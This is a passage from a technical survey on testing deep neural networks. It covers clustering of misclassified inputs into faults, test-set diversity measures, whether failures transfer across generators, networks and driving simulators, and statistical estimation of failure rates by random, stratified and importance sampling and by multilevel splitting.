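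Riccio and Tonella discarded disputed images, which is reasonable when counting failures. In a boundary search, though, those images may be closest to the true boundary between the classes, so a tester should keep them and count them separately.

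## Grouping failing inputs into distinct failures

Even after people confirm the labels, a tester can have far too many failures to study. On one map, DeepHyperion found over 7,000 failing images of the digit 5 per run. Many of them probably fail for the same reason, and a developer needs a short list of reasons. In ordinary software, a developer can often trace hundreds of failures to one faulty line of code. A network has no such line, so researchers group similar failing inputs and count each group as one fault.

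### What counts as one fault

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) defines a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. Nobody can observe such a cause directly in a network, so *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) clusters the misclassified images and assumes that each cluster has its own cause. The paper describes this as an approximation.

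*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) defines a fault type more simply, as a pair of true and predicted labels. Every 7 that the network reads as a 1 then has the same fault, and ten classes allow 10 × 9 = 90 types. This count doesn't depend on any settings, but it can be too low or too high. A broken 5 and a 5 with a closed loop might both be read as a 6 for different reasons, yet they count as one type. Fahmy and colleagues found a group of eye images that a gaze classifier mislabelled in several ways, all because the eyes were looking straight ahead and the classifier had no class for that.

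Researchers haven't settled on one definition of a distinct failure. *CAFD* (2026) counts clusters, while *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* counts error types. Others use "fault" for a defect in the network or its training, but Humbatova, Kim and colleagues point out that several different changes can repair the same faulty network equally well.

Clustering also puts each image in at most one group, although a 5 can be thin, tilted and broken at once.

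### From failing images to clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues group misclassified images as follows:

1. Run each image through VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and record 512 of its internal outputs as features.
2. Add the image's true label and the tested network's wrong answer.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into a few with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
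4. Run HDBSCAN, which treats crowded regions as clusters and discards isolated images as noise.
5. Inspect the clusters, then adjust the settings if they look poor.

HDBSCAN refines DBSCAN, which is easier to follow by hand. DBSCAN needs a radius, ε, and a minimum number of images. An image is a core point if at least that many images, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other share a cluster. Any other image joins a cluster if it lies within ε of one of that cluster's core points, and is otherwise treated as noise.

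Suppose the compression leaves one number per image, and ten failing 5s land at 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 7.0, 7.8, 8.6 and 12.0. With a minimum of three images, the number of "faults" depends on the radius:

| Radius ε | Clusters | Images discarded as noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 |

The network and its failures are the same in every row. At 1.5, the first two clusters merge because the gap between 1.6 and 3.0 is only 1.4. A boundary search can also cause two unrelated groups to merge, because it moves in small steps and may leave a trail of intermediate images between them.

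SAFE, a clustering tool introduced in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), chooses the radius by sorting the images by distance to their nearest neighbour and looking for a sharp jump. Here, six images have a distance of 0.3, three have 0.8 and one has 3.4, so the radius would be about 0.8, giving three clusters.

SAFE then chooses the minimum number of images by the silhouette score. For one image, this is

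$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means a compact, well-separated cluster. In the example, the average is 0.78 for three clusters and 0.76 for two, which is hardly a reason to prefer three. The score also measures only how compact the clusters are, so it can't show whether their members share a cause.

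The choice of compression method can matter even more than the radius. For a set of Android apps, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) reports an average cluster quality of 0.87 with UMAP and −0.21 with PCA, the older method that SAFE uses. But UMAP tends to pull data into tight clumps, which could raise the score even if the clumps mean little.

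A tester can also set the threshold from human judgements. *Dynasto* (2026) calibrates its threshold for duplicate driving failures on about 100 scenarios sorted by hand into similar and distinct ones. This is probably the best approach when people can agree on what counts as the same failure.

Clustering can miss rare failures. The SAFE paper gives the example of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. If the minimum cluster size is above ten, the algorithm discards them all as noise. A rare failure could be the most dangerous one, so testers should look through the noise as well as the clusters.

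### Measuring how varied a test set is

If similar inputs tend to fail for the same reason, a varied test set should reveal more faults than a repetitive one of the same size. Geometric diversity measures variety without labels or access to the tested network. It puts the VGG-16 features of each input in one row of a matrix $V$ and computes

$$G = \det(VV^{T})$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two inputs with two features each, it is the squared area of a parallelogram:

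| Input 1 | Input 2 | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) | 5.76 |

The scores in the first three rows are as they should be. The last row has the same two directions as the second, but its features are twice as large, which multiplies the score by 16. Geometric diversity therefore also increases with the size of the feature values. One exact duplicate makes the score 0 for the whole set, and so does having more inputs than features.

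Another measure, the standard deviation of the features, can be higher for two tight groups than for an even spread. For a single feature, the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 have one of 3.7.

Failure sparseness is the average distance from each failure to the failure farthest from it. It can decrease when a tool finds more failures, as it does on DeepHyperion's maps. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) uses the same measure for a robot arm's failing tests.

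Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested three diversity measures by starting with 100 images of one class and adding other classes one at a time. Geometric diversity rose at every step, and the standard deviation mostly rose. A compression distance, similar to the one Feldt and Dobslaw proposed for ordinary software, didn't rise consistently and took about an hour to compute for each set.

They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and counted how many fault clusters were represented in each set. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with this count in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and test set size. Neuron boundary coverage, the measure based on activation limits, had one in only 2 of the 30.

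The correlations are consistent but weak. In four of the six pairs of network and dataset, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse of two random sets would contain more faults only about 60% of the time. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because the study used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to form the fault clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did check whether sets that covered more clusters of ordinary images also covered more fault clusters, and found no link on two networks. Repeating the study with different features for the two measurements would be a stronger check.

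### Choosing tests with DeepGD

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) chooses which images people should label. It evolves whole sets of images with NSGA-II, the algorithm in DeepJanus, trying to raise both the average DeepGini uncertainty score and the geometric diversity of the set.

They judge a set $S$ by its fault detection rate:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{faults found by } S}{\min(|S|,\ \text{all known faults})}$$

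The minimum is there because 100 images can't reveal more than 100 faults. These are the results for sets of 100 images:

| Dataset and network | Misclassified test images | Clusters | Random | One minus top score | DeepGini | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 85 | 13% | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 137 | 12% | 41% | 28% | 42% |
| FashionMNIST, LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 141 | 10% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
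| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 1,707 | 187 | 14% | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,384 | 177 | 11% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 147 | 11% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

In the first row, 40% means 34 of the 85 clusters. DeepGD was best or tied for best in every row, and on average it beat the next-best method that doesn't use the network's internals by 2 percentage points. That lead is small given how much the number of faults depends on the clustering settings.

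The cluster counts are rough. LeNet-1 made 27% more errors than LeNet-5 on the same digits but had 61% more clusters, which may be due as much to the settings as to the networks. In another study, Kim and colleagues used a different method and divided the entire CIFAR-10 test set into only 40 clusters, fewer than a quarter of the number found here among the failures alone.

Retraining gives evidence that doesn't depend on the clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each network with 300 selected images added to its training data, then tested it on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered test images. DeepGD's selections improved accuracy the most on all six networks. On LeNet-5 with MNIST, the gain was 15.8 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for the next-best selection.

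Computing the diversity of many candidate sets takes time. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes a faster method, SETS, in which the number of diversity calculations grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of candidates.

### Grouping by explanation

Two images can look alike and still fail for different reasons. HUDD, a tool by Fahmy and colleagues, therefore groups failing images by how much each neuron in the tested network contributed to the wrong answer. It estimates these contributions by working backwards from the output, then clusters images with similar patterns of contributions, using the layer that gives the most compact clusters.

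On the gaze classifier, HUDD grouped 5,371 failing images into 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster would see 80 images, or 1.5% of the total. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze angle was close to a threshold between two classes.

Those threshold clusters matter for boundary testing because they show that some failures concentrate at an expected boundary. This classifier has one, unlike a digit classifier, because its gaze classes have written limits, such as 67.5° and 112.5° for "top centre".

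To check the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues used the settings of the simulator that generated the images. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as the class thresholds, and looked for clusters in which one setting varied little and had an average close to a listed value. They found this in 87% of the gaze clusters, 88% of the clusters for a head-pose classifier and 57% of those for a classifier that detects closed eyes. But their definition of "close" was generous, since each gaze class spans 45° and an average within 11.25° of either threshold counted, so half of all angles would qualify.

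SAFE groups images by their VGG-16 features and needs no access to the tested network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 variants of the two tools on failures with known causes, such as poor lighting. The best variant combined features from a pretrained network with UMAP and DBSCAN. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. This is good evidence that clustering can separate failures whose causes visibly change the whole image, but failures caused by a small change to one pen stroke may be harder to separate.

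Different explanation methods can also group the same failures differently. In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella compared feature maps with Integrated Gradients and LIME, two methods that highlight the pixels or words behind an answer. They used 250 misclassified images of the digit 5 and 250 misclassified film reviews. The average similarity between the groupings was about 0.65, roughly the score when one method would move 23 of the 100 images in another method's cluster elsewhere.

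Even this may overstate the agreement, because a map that put every image in one cell would get a perfect similarity of 1 with any other grouping. The highest similarity for digits, 0.94, came from a map with only one feature and five cells.

The study also included 48 questionnaires completed by software engineering researchers, who could select any explanation they found plausible. Respondents selected none in 37% of their answers about digits and 13% of those about reviews. A developer can therefore still lack a usable reason for the failures, even when the inputs are neatly grouped and the heat map is plausible.

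### Checking a cluster

If the images in a cluster are misclassified for the same reason, retraining the network on some of them should correct its errors on the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters for each CIFAR-10 network. They added 85% of a cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%, repeating this five times per cluster. The retrained networks correctly classified 67–69% of the held-out images, compared with 28–30% of the images in other clusters.

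The difference of about 39 percentage points is encouraging but could have other explanations. The clustering uses the labels, so a cluster may consist mostly of cats that the network misclassifies as dogs. Retraining on them could make the network predict "cat" more often, which would correct errors on other cat images regardless of what caused those errors. A fairer comparison would use other clusters with the same pair of labels.

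Some of the 28–30% may also come from retraining itself, since a retrained network gets different images wrong. Retraining once without the extra images would measure this effect. With generated inputs, a tester should also keep all images from one seed in either the training set or the test set, or the network may only have to recognise near-copies of images it was trained on.

Generating new members of a cluster tests the suspected cause more directly. Suppose a tester suspects from a cluster that the classifier fails on thin, broken 5s. The tester could take 50 new seeds, make each one thin and broken, have people confirm that the results are still 5s, and then thicken and reconnect the strokes of the same images. If 40 of the thin, broken versions fail and only 5 of the repaired ones do, the explanation is probably right. If hardly any of the thin, broken versions fail, the cluster may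 have depended on a few unusual seeds.

A cluster may also reflect bias in the generator. In Zohdinasab and colleagues' comparison, 204 of the 250 failing 5s came from SINVAD, 35 from DeepJanus and 11 from the MNIST test set. A large cluster there could reflect only the shapes SINVAD tends to produce. Testers should therefore report the generators and seeds behind each cluster. For driving failures, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends running at least the final failures in a second simulator.

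## Testing whether a boundary holds outside the generator that found it

Like a cluster of failures, any boundary found by search may reflect the generator as much as the network. If a generator $G$ turns settings $z$ into an input $G(z)$, and $B$ is the system's whole boundary, a search can only find

$$B \cap \{G(z) : z \text{ is an allowed setting}\}$$

The generator's settings might be control points for a pen stroke or the numbers in a latent code. The failures are real, since anyone can run the network on the saved inputs and see the same wrong answers. The test is whether inputs from a different source that share the same recognisable features also fail more often than comparable inputs without them.

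### A search along one curve

Suppose two features describe every handwritten 5: how far it leans, $x$, and how wide the gap in its stroke is, $y$. The seed is at (0, 0), and the classifier fails whenever the gap is wider than 1. The result of a search depends on what the generator can draw:

| What the generator can draw | Where it meets the boundary | Distance from seed |
|---|---|---|
| Any lean and any gap | (0, 1) | 1 |
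| Only digits with $y = x$ | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Only digits with $y = x^2/4$ and $x \geq 0$ | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| Only digits with no gap, $y = 0$ | nowhere | – |

Restricting the search to one generator's outputs can make the boundary look further away than it is, but never closer, just as searching in only a few directions can. The restriction can also mislead a tester about the cause of failures. Every failure on the curve $y = x^2/4$ leans by more than 2, so a tester would probably attribute the failures to the lean, which has no effect. A second generator that varies the two features separately would correct this mistake.

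### Transfer to another generator

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (GIFTbench, by Merabishvili and colleagues) ran the same genetic search on the same classifiers with three kinds of generative model. Each model supplied 100 seeds. For each seed the classifier labelled correctly, the search had 250 rounds to make the classifier fail. The table gives the number of reported failures, followed by the number of those failures that people judged to be valid and to match the seed's label.

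| Dataset and mutation size | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 4 / 2 | 8 / 5 | 44 / 6 |
| MNIST, large | 99 / 36 | 96 / 42 | 87 / 12 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 32 / 5 | 46 / 4 | 78 / 29 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 39 / 4 | 69 / 5 | 87 / 37 |

(StyleGAN is one example of a GAN.)

With small mutations on MNIST, the search made the classifier fail on 4% of the autoencoder's usable seeds and 51% of the diffusion model's. With large mutations, the search succeeded on nearly all seeds, but the diffusion model had the fewest confirmed failures. These rates therefore depend on the generator and the mutation size as well as the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model led the GAN 37 to 5, a difference of 32 that the paper's text misreports as 32 times as many.

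The same mutation size also doesn't mean the same amount of change in each model. The search adds random noise to every number in the code, scaled to the range of the model's codes. The diffusion model's code has 16,384 numbers and the MNIST autoencoder's has 400, so the same relative noise gives the diffusion model a noise vector about √(16,384/400) ≈ 6.4 times as long. This could explain part of the diffusion model's lead with small mutations.

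Changing a single generator setting can affect the results. On CIFAR-10, Merabishvili and colleagues needed 118 seeds to get 16 valid failures when they used truncation to move each code halfway to the average, fewer than half the seeds they needed without truncation.

None of this shows whether two generators find the same failing region. GIFTbench couldn't easily have tested that, because the autoencoder started from real test images and the other two models started from random codes. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares four more tools, including SINVAD, on three shared networks. But it measures how often the tools succeed and how much they change the images, so it doesn't show whether their failing regions match either.

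### Transfer to another network

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, studied whether a tester could reuse inputs generated for other networks instead of running a new search. They clustered the failures of the network under test into fault types, much as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. They then measured coverage, which is the percentage of the fault types revealed by the network's own generated tests that the borrowed tests also reveal. If its own tests reveal 20 types and a borrowed set reveals 7 of them, the coverage is 35%.

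They used five architectures for CIFAR-10 and five for film reviews, and trained each ten times. The ranges below are across architectures:

| How the tests were made | One borrowed set, chosen by similarity | Four sets, chosen by similarity | Four random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 30–46% | 71–83% | 69–79% |
| Changes inside a GAN | 23–35% | 58–76% | 57–74% |
| Word changes in reviews | 33–40% | 74–77% | 68–70% |

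A single borrowed set missed more than half of the fault types in every case. Four sets did much better, but choosing them by network similarity rather than at random added at most 9 percentage points. For one small network, PreResNet-20, the similarity measure that worked best for the VGG networks tended to favour the worse sources of pixel tests (median rank correlation of −0.22).

These figures lack an important baseline. Tambon and colleagues could have generated a second test set for the same network from different seeds and measured its overlap with the first. If that overlap were only 50%, a 46% overlap with another network's test set would be excellent. However, all the image test sets started from the same inputs, which probably raised the overlap between networks.

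The study also excluded copies of the tested architecture as sources, so it doesn't show how well failures survive retraining. Somepalli and colleagues compared retrained copies, which is closer to that question, but they used blends of images instead of generated failures.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Tambon, 2024) includes GIST alongside DiffEval, a method for finding coding tasks that are hard for language models. DiffEval measures each task's difficulty using several models and several versions of the prompt. If most models fail a task however the prompt is worded, that is better evidence of a general weakness than one failed prompt.

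### Transfer to another simulator

A company that can't afford an accurate replica of its own car has to test in general-purpose simulators, which may disagree. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried combining two of them, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. They worked in four steps:

1. Run DeepHyperion separately in each simulator to fill a map of roads, with the number of turns and the curvature as axes.
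2. Drive every road from one simulator in the other as well.
3. In each cell, multiply the two failure rates. A cell gets a high score only if the car often fails there in both simulators.
4. Drive all the roads in a third simulator and compare the maps.

The third simulator is a digital twin, meaning a replica of one specific vehicle, in this case an electric car at 1:16 scale. The researchers tested three steering networks, each trained once on simulator images and once on images that a GAN had made look like camera footage. The table gives the correlation between each map's failure rates and the twin's:

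| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulator | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulator | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but on average it barely beat BeamNG alone. It mainly protects testers from picking the worse simulator, since they wouldn't know in advance that Udacity was usually weaker. With realistic images, the combined map explained only about a fifth of the variation in the twin's failure rates. The networks using realistic images completed 95% of a set of random roads, compared with 69% for the others, so they had fewer failures to predict.

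For example, on roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, one network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG. The combined score was therefore zero, and the car also passed in the twin. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, the network always failed in both simulators and failed half the time in the twin.

Multiplying the rates, though, doesn't show whether the car fails on the same roads in both simulators. If it fails on half the roads in a cell in each simulator, the product is 0.25 whether those roads are the same or completely different. Counting the roads on which it fails in both would measure the overlap.

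The agreement may also be higher than a tester normally sees, because Biagiola and colleagues trained every network on images from all three simulators. They note that an earlier study found low agreement between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a pedestrian detection system.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey (which served as the twin). Of the failures found by single-simulator searches, 47% were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 70% for the paper's method. That method runs every road in two simulators during the search. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity, so the failure was not valid.

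Some of this disagreement is chance, since the same road can pass and fail on repeated drives in one simulator. A tester should measure that first by rerunning the failures in the simulator that found them. Agreement among the simulators doesn't prove that a defect is real, because all three might render the road surface too cleanly. A failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces might still happen on a real road.

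### Transfer to real data or the physical system

Biagiola and colleagues didn't drive the physical car on their roads, but relied on an earlier finding that the twin's steering angles had a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the real car's. That finding is encouraging, but two cars can have similar steering angles overall and still fail on different bends.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares full simulation, two setups that mix real and simulated parts, and fully real driving, using a small car with a camera and a laser scanner. It finds that some failures do not transfer between setups, and traces this to differences in how the car moves, what it senses or how it behaves.

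The mixed setups help with this because, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out, an experiment can combine simulated and real parts. If a car leaves its lane in simulation but stays in it when the real car drives with simulated camera images, the simulated motion is the likely cause. If it leaves the lane in both of those tests but not when the real car uses a real camera, the simulated images are the more likely cause.

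Testing on collected data takes much less effort for digits. In Zohdinasab's maps, some cells contained generated failures even though the classifier got every training image in those cells right, which suggests that some failures don't carry over to collected data. But the classifier had learned from those images, so new handwriting would be a fairer test.

### A protocol for checking one region

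Suppose a search finds that a digit classifier fails on 80% of the thin, left-leaning 5s that one generator produced. A tester could check this region as follows:

1. Define the region by features measured on the finished image, such as the number of bright pixels and the slope of a line through the digit. Fix the limits before making any new inputs. Latent codes and control points won't work, because other generators don't share them.
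2. Pick a second generator of a different kind. From each new seed, make one 5 inside the region and one outside it, with about the same amount of change. The classifier's scores must not guide this step, since a search can find failures almost anywhere.
3. Collect real 5s that neither generator trained on, and sort them by the same features. Match those inside the region with others of similar image quality.
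4. Have people label all the images without knowing which group they belong to. Drop any pair in which either image is no longer a 5.
5. Compare the failure rates inside and outside the region.

Say 200 pairs remain after labelling. The classifier fails on both images in 4 pairs, on only the inside image in $b = 34$, on only the outside image in $c = 6$, and on neither in 156. With $n = 200$, the difference in failure rates and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

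$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.14 \pm 0.06$$

The collected digits aren't in pairs, so their interval below comes from combining the Wilson intervals of the two groups (Newcombe's method).

| Source | Failures inside | Failures outside | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generator | 38 of 200 (19%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 points (8 to 20) |
| Collected digits | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 8 points (2 to 18) |

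In this example, the weakness exists outside the first generator, but at a much lower rate than the original 80%. The classifier handles most thin, left-leaning 5s correctly. Some of the gap is expected, because the original samples came from a search for failures and the new ones didn't.

If the second generator confirms the region but the collected digits don't, both generators may be adding the same flaw, such as blur. Or the collected digits may be less extreme, so the tester should compare how the two groups are spread within the region. A small sample could also miss the failures. With none among 60 collected digits, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

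A tester who checks 20 regions should use wider intervals, because on average one 95% interval in 20 will exclude zero by chance even if no region is special. Using 99.75% intervals would keep the risk of making even one such mistake at about 5%.

For the steering network, a second simulator replaces the second generator, and the network needs to drive each road several times. The region should be defined by properties of the road, such as its tightest bend, because defining it by distance from the lane edge would make the test circular.

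### Comparing two versions with one generator

If the same generator, seeds and settings find fewer confirmed failures in a new version of a network, the new version has improved on those inputs, whether or not they resemble real ones. This makes a generator useful for catching changes between releases, but the improvement may not extend to other inputs.

Take the generator restricted to $y = x^2/4$ again. The old version fails when the gap is wider than 1. Suppose the new version fails when $y > x/2 + 3/4$:

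| Version | Boundary found on the curve | Distance on the curve | True nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| New | (3, 2.25) | 3.75 | 0.67 |

The search would report that the new version is much more robust, although its nearest boundary has moved closer to the seed.

Riccio and Tonella's experiment shows that the choice of generator affects comparisons of real networks too, since DeepJanus distinguished their good and poor classifiers and DLFuzz didn't. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest after retraining on generated failures, because the new version may only have learned to classify images with the generator's blur or odd strokes.

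Reusing old failures also biases the comparison, because the old version gets none of them right. A fairer test runs a new search on each version, then tests each version on the failures found in the other. If the new version fails on 40% of the old version's failures, and the old version fails on 42% of the new version's, the retraining has mostly replaced one set of failures with another.

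## Estimating how often the system fails near its frontier

A region of failures can include real inputs, not just generated ones, and still add little to the failure rate in use. Suppose a digit classifier fails on 80% of thin, left-leaning 5s, but only one in 100,000 of its inputs is such a 5. That region adds 0.8 × 0.00001 = 0.000008 to the failure rate. If the classifier also fails on 1% of slightly blurred digits, and these make up 20% of inputs, they add 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 250 times as much. A boundary search would report the first region because it looks for inputs that are likely to fail, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use.

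The overall failure rate is a weighted sum over regions:

$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the chance of failure in region $i$ and $w_i$ is the region's share of uses. The shares make up the operational distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a system is. Boundary searches are debug testing, so dividing the number of failures they find by the number of tests they run doesn't give the system's failure rate. The misbehaviour probabilities that Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate for the cells of a feature map don't give it either.

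### Random testing and the rule of three

The simplest assessment draws inputs at random from the operational distribution and has people label them. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ passes:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

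By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in $n$ tests, its failure rate is below 3/$n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests with no failures.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so a good system can easily miss the target. For example, a system that fails once in two million uses has half the allowed failure rate, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million tests.

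Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the failure rates that engineers accept elsewhere. For safety parts that operate only occasionally, the limit runs from one failure in 10 uses for the lowest-risk parts to one in 10,000 for the highest-risk ones, which would take 30 to 30,000 tests. For road vehicles it is one failure in 100 million driving hours. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. (The limit applies to the whole vehicle. A classifier inside it can fail more often if other parts catch its mistakes.)

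### Testing more where failures are likely

Knowing where the frontier lies can reduce the number of tests. One way is stratified sampling, with each group's results weighted by its share of use. Suppose 1% of digits are thin and left-leaning. The classifier fails on 20% of those and on 0.01% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 0.21%. Here is how two plans for 1,000 tests compare:

| Plan | Thin, left-leaning digits tested | Other digits tested | Standard error |
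|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 10 | about 990 | 0.145 points |
| Stratified | 288 | 712 | 0.044 points |

Random testing would need almost 11,000 tests to match the precision of the stratified plan. The plan gives each group tests in proportion to $w_i\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$, which is the most efficient split. The tester doesn't know $f_i$ in advance, so they would have to estimate it from a small pilot sample.

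However, the 712 tests on other digits will probably all pass. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate for that group at 0.42%, which is twice the true rate for the whole system. Stratified sampling gives a much better estimate, but it hardly reduces the number of tests needed to prove that everything away from the known frontier is safe.

Importance sampling takes the same idea down to single inputs. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours likely failures, then corrects for this by weighting each failure:

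$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If an input appears 500 times as often in the tests as in real use, a failure on it gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose a boundary search found the thin 5s but missed a second weakness, on faint digits:

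| Inputs | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |
| Thin, left-leaning | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50% |
| Faint | 1% | 0 | – | 20% |

The true failure rate is 0.0005 + 0.002 = 0.0025. In 1,000 tests, about 250 thin digits fail, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, a fifth of the true rate. Its standard error is only about 0.00003, so the estimate looks very precise, and the tester could not tell from the results that it is too low.

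Including a few faint digits doesn't help much. If they make up 0.1% of the tests, each failure on a faint digit has a weight of 10. About 82% of such runs contain no faint failure and still give an estimate of roughly 0.0005, while a run with one gives about 0.0105, roughly four times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but most testers will do only one run.

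Drawing half the tests from the operational distribution is safer. Every input is then at least half as common in the tests as in use, so no weight can exceed 2. Even so, 37% of runs of 1,000 tests would contain no faint failure.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to choose between versions of their humanoid agent. For classifiers, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier sampling methods. Li and colleagues (2019) used stratified sampling to make operational testing more efficient, and Guerriero and colleagues (2021) sampled in a way that exposes many errors while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased.

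### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when inputs have many dimensions, because a good $q$ is hard to find. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead adapted multilevel splitting, which physicists first used around 1950. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from a chosen distribution, such as random pixel changes of limited size to one image.
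2. Score each input by its raw-score margin with the sign reversed, so that a positive result is a failure.
3. Set a threshold that the top 10% of inputs reach, and discard the rest. If the threshold would be above 0, use 0.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that take it below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0.
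6. Multiply together the shares of inputs that reached each threshold.

If six rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% of the inputs in the last round are failures, the estimate is 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.3 = 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Like a boundary search, splitting pushes inputs towards a lower margin, but it also tracks how much rarer they become at each step. If each round keeps 10%, estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes about six rounds, and one in a billion takes about nine. With 1,000 small changes per copy, each round requires about ten million runs of the network.

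Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 of these properties and none of the other 328. Ten billion random samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

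On image classifiers, estimates from splitting and random sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for random sampling to measure. For a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and random sampling took about an hour.

These figures measure how often the system fails on inputs spread evenly over a small region around each image. They are not failure rates in use, because a camera's noise isn't spread that way, and they cover only the images the tester chose. Splitting can also miss a small failing region if none of the first 10,000 inputs lands near it and the surrounding inputs score as safe. Webb and colleagues add that splitting may be the wrong tool against an attacker, who needs only one failure, however rare.

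### Combining failure rates with an operational profile

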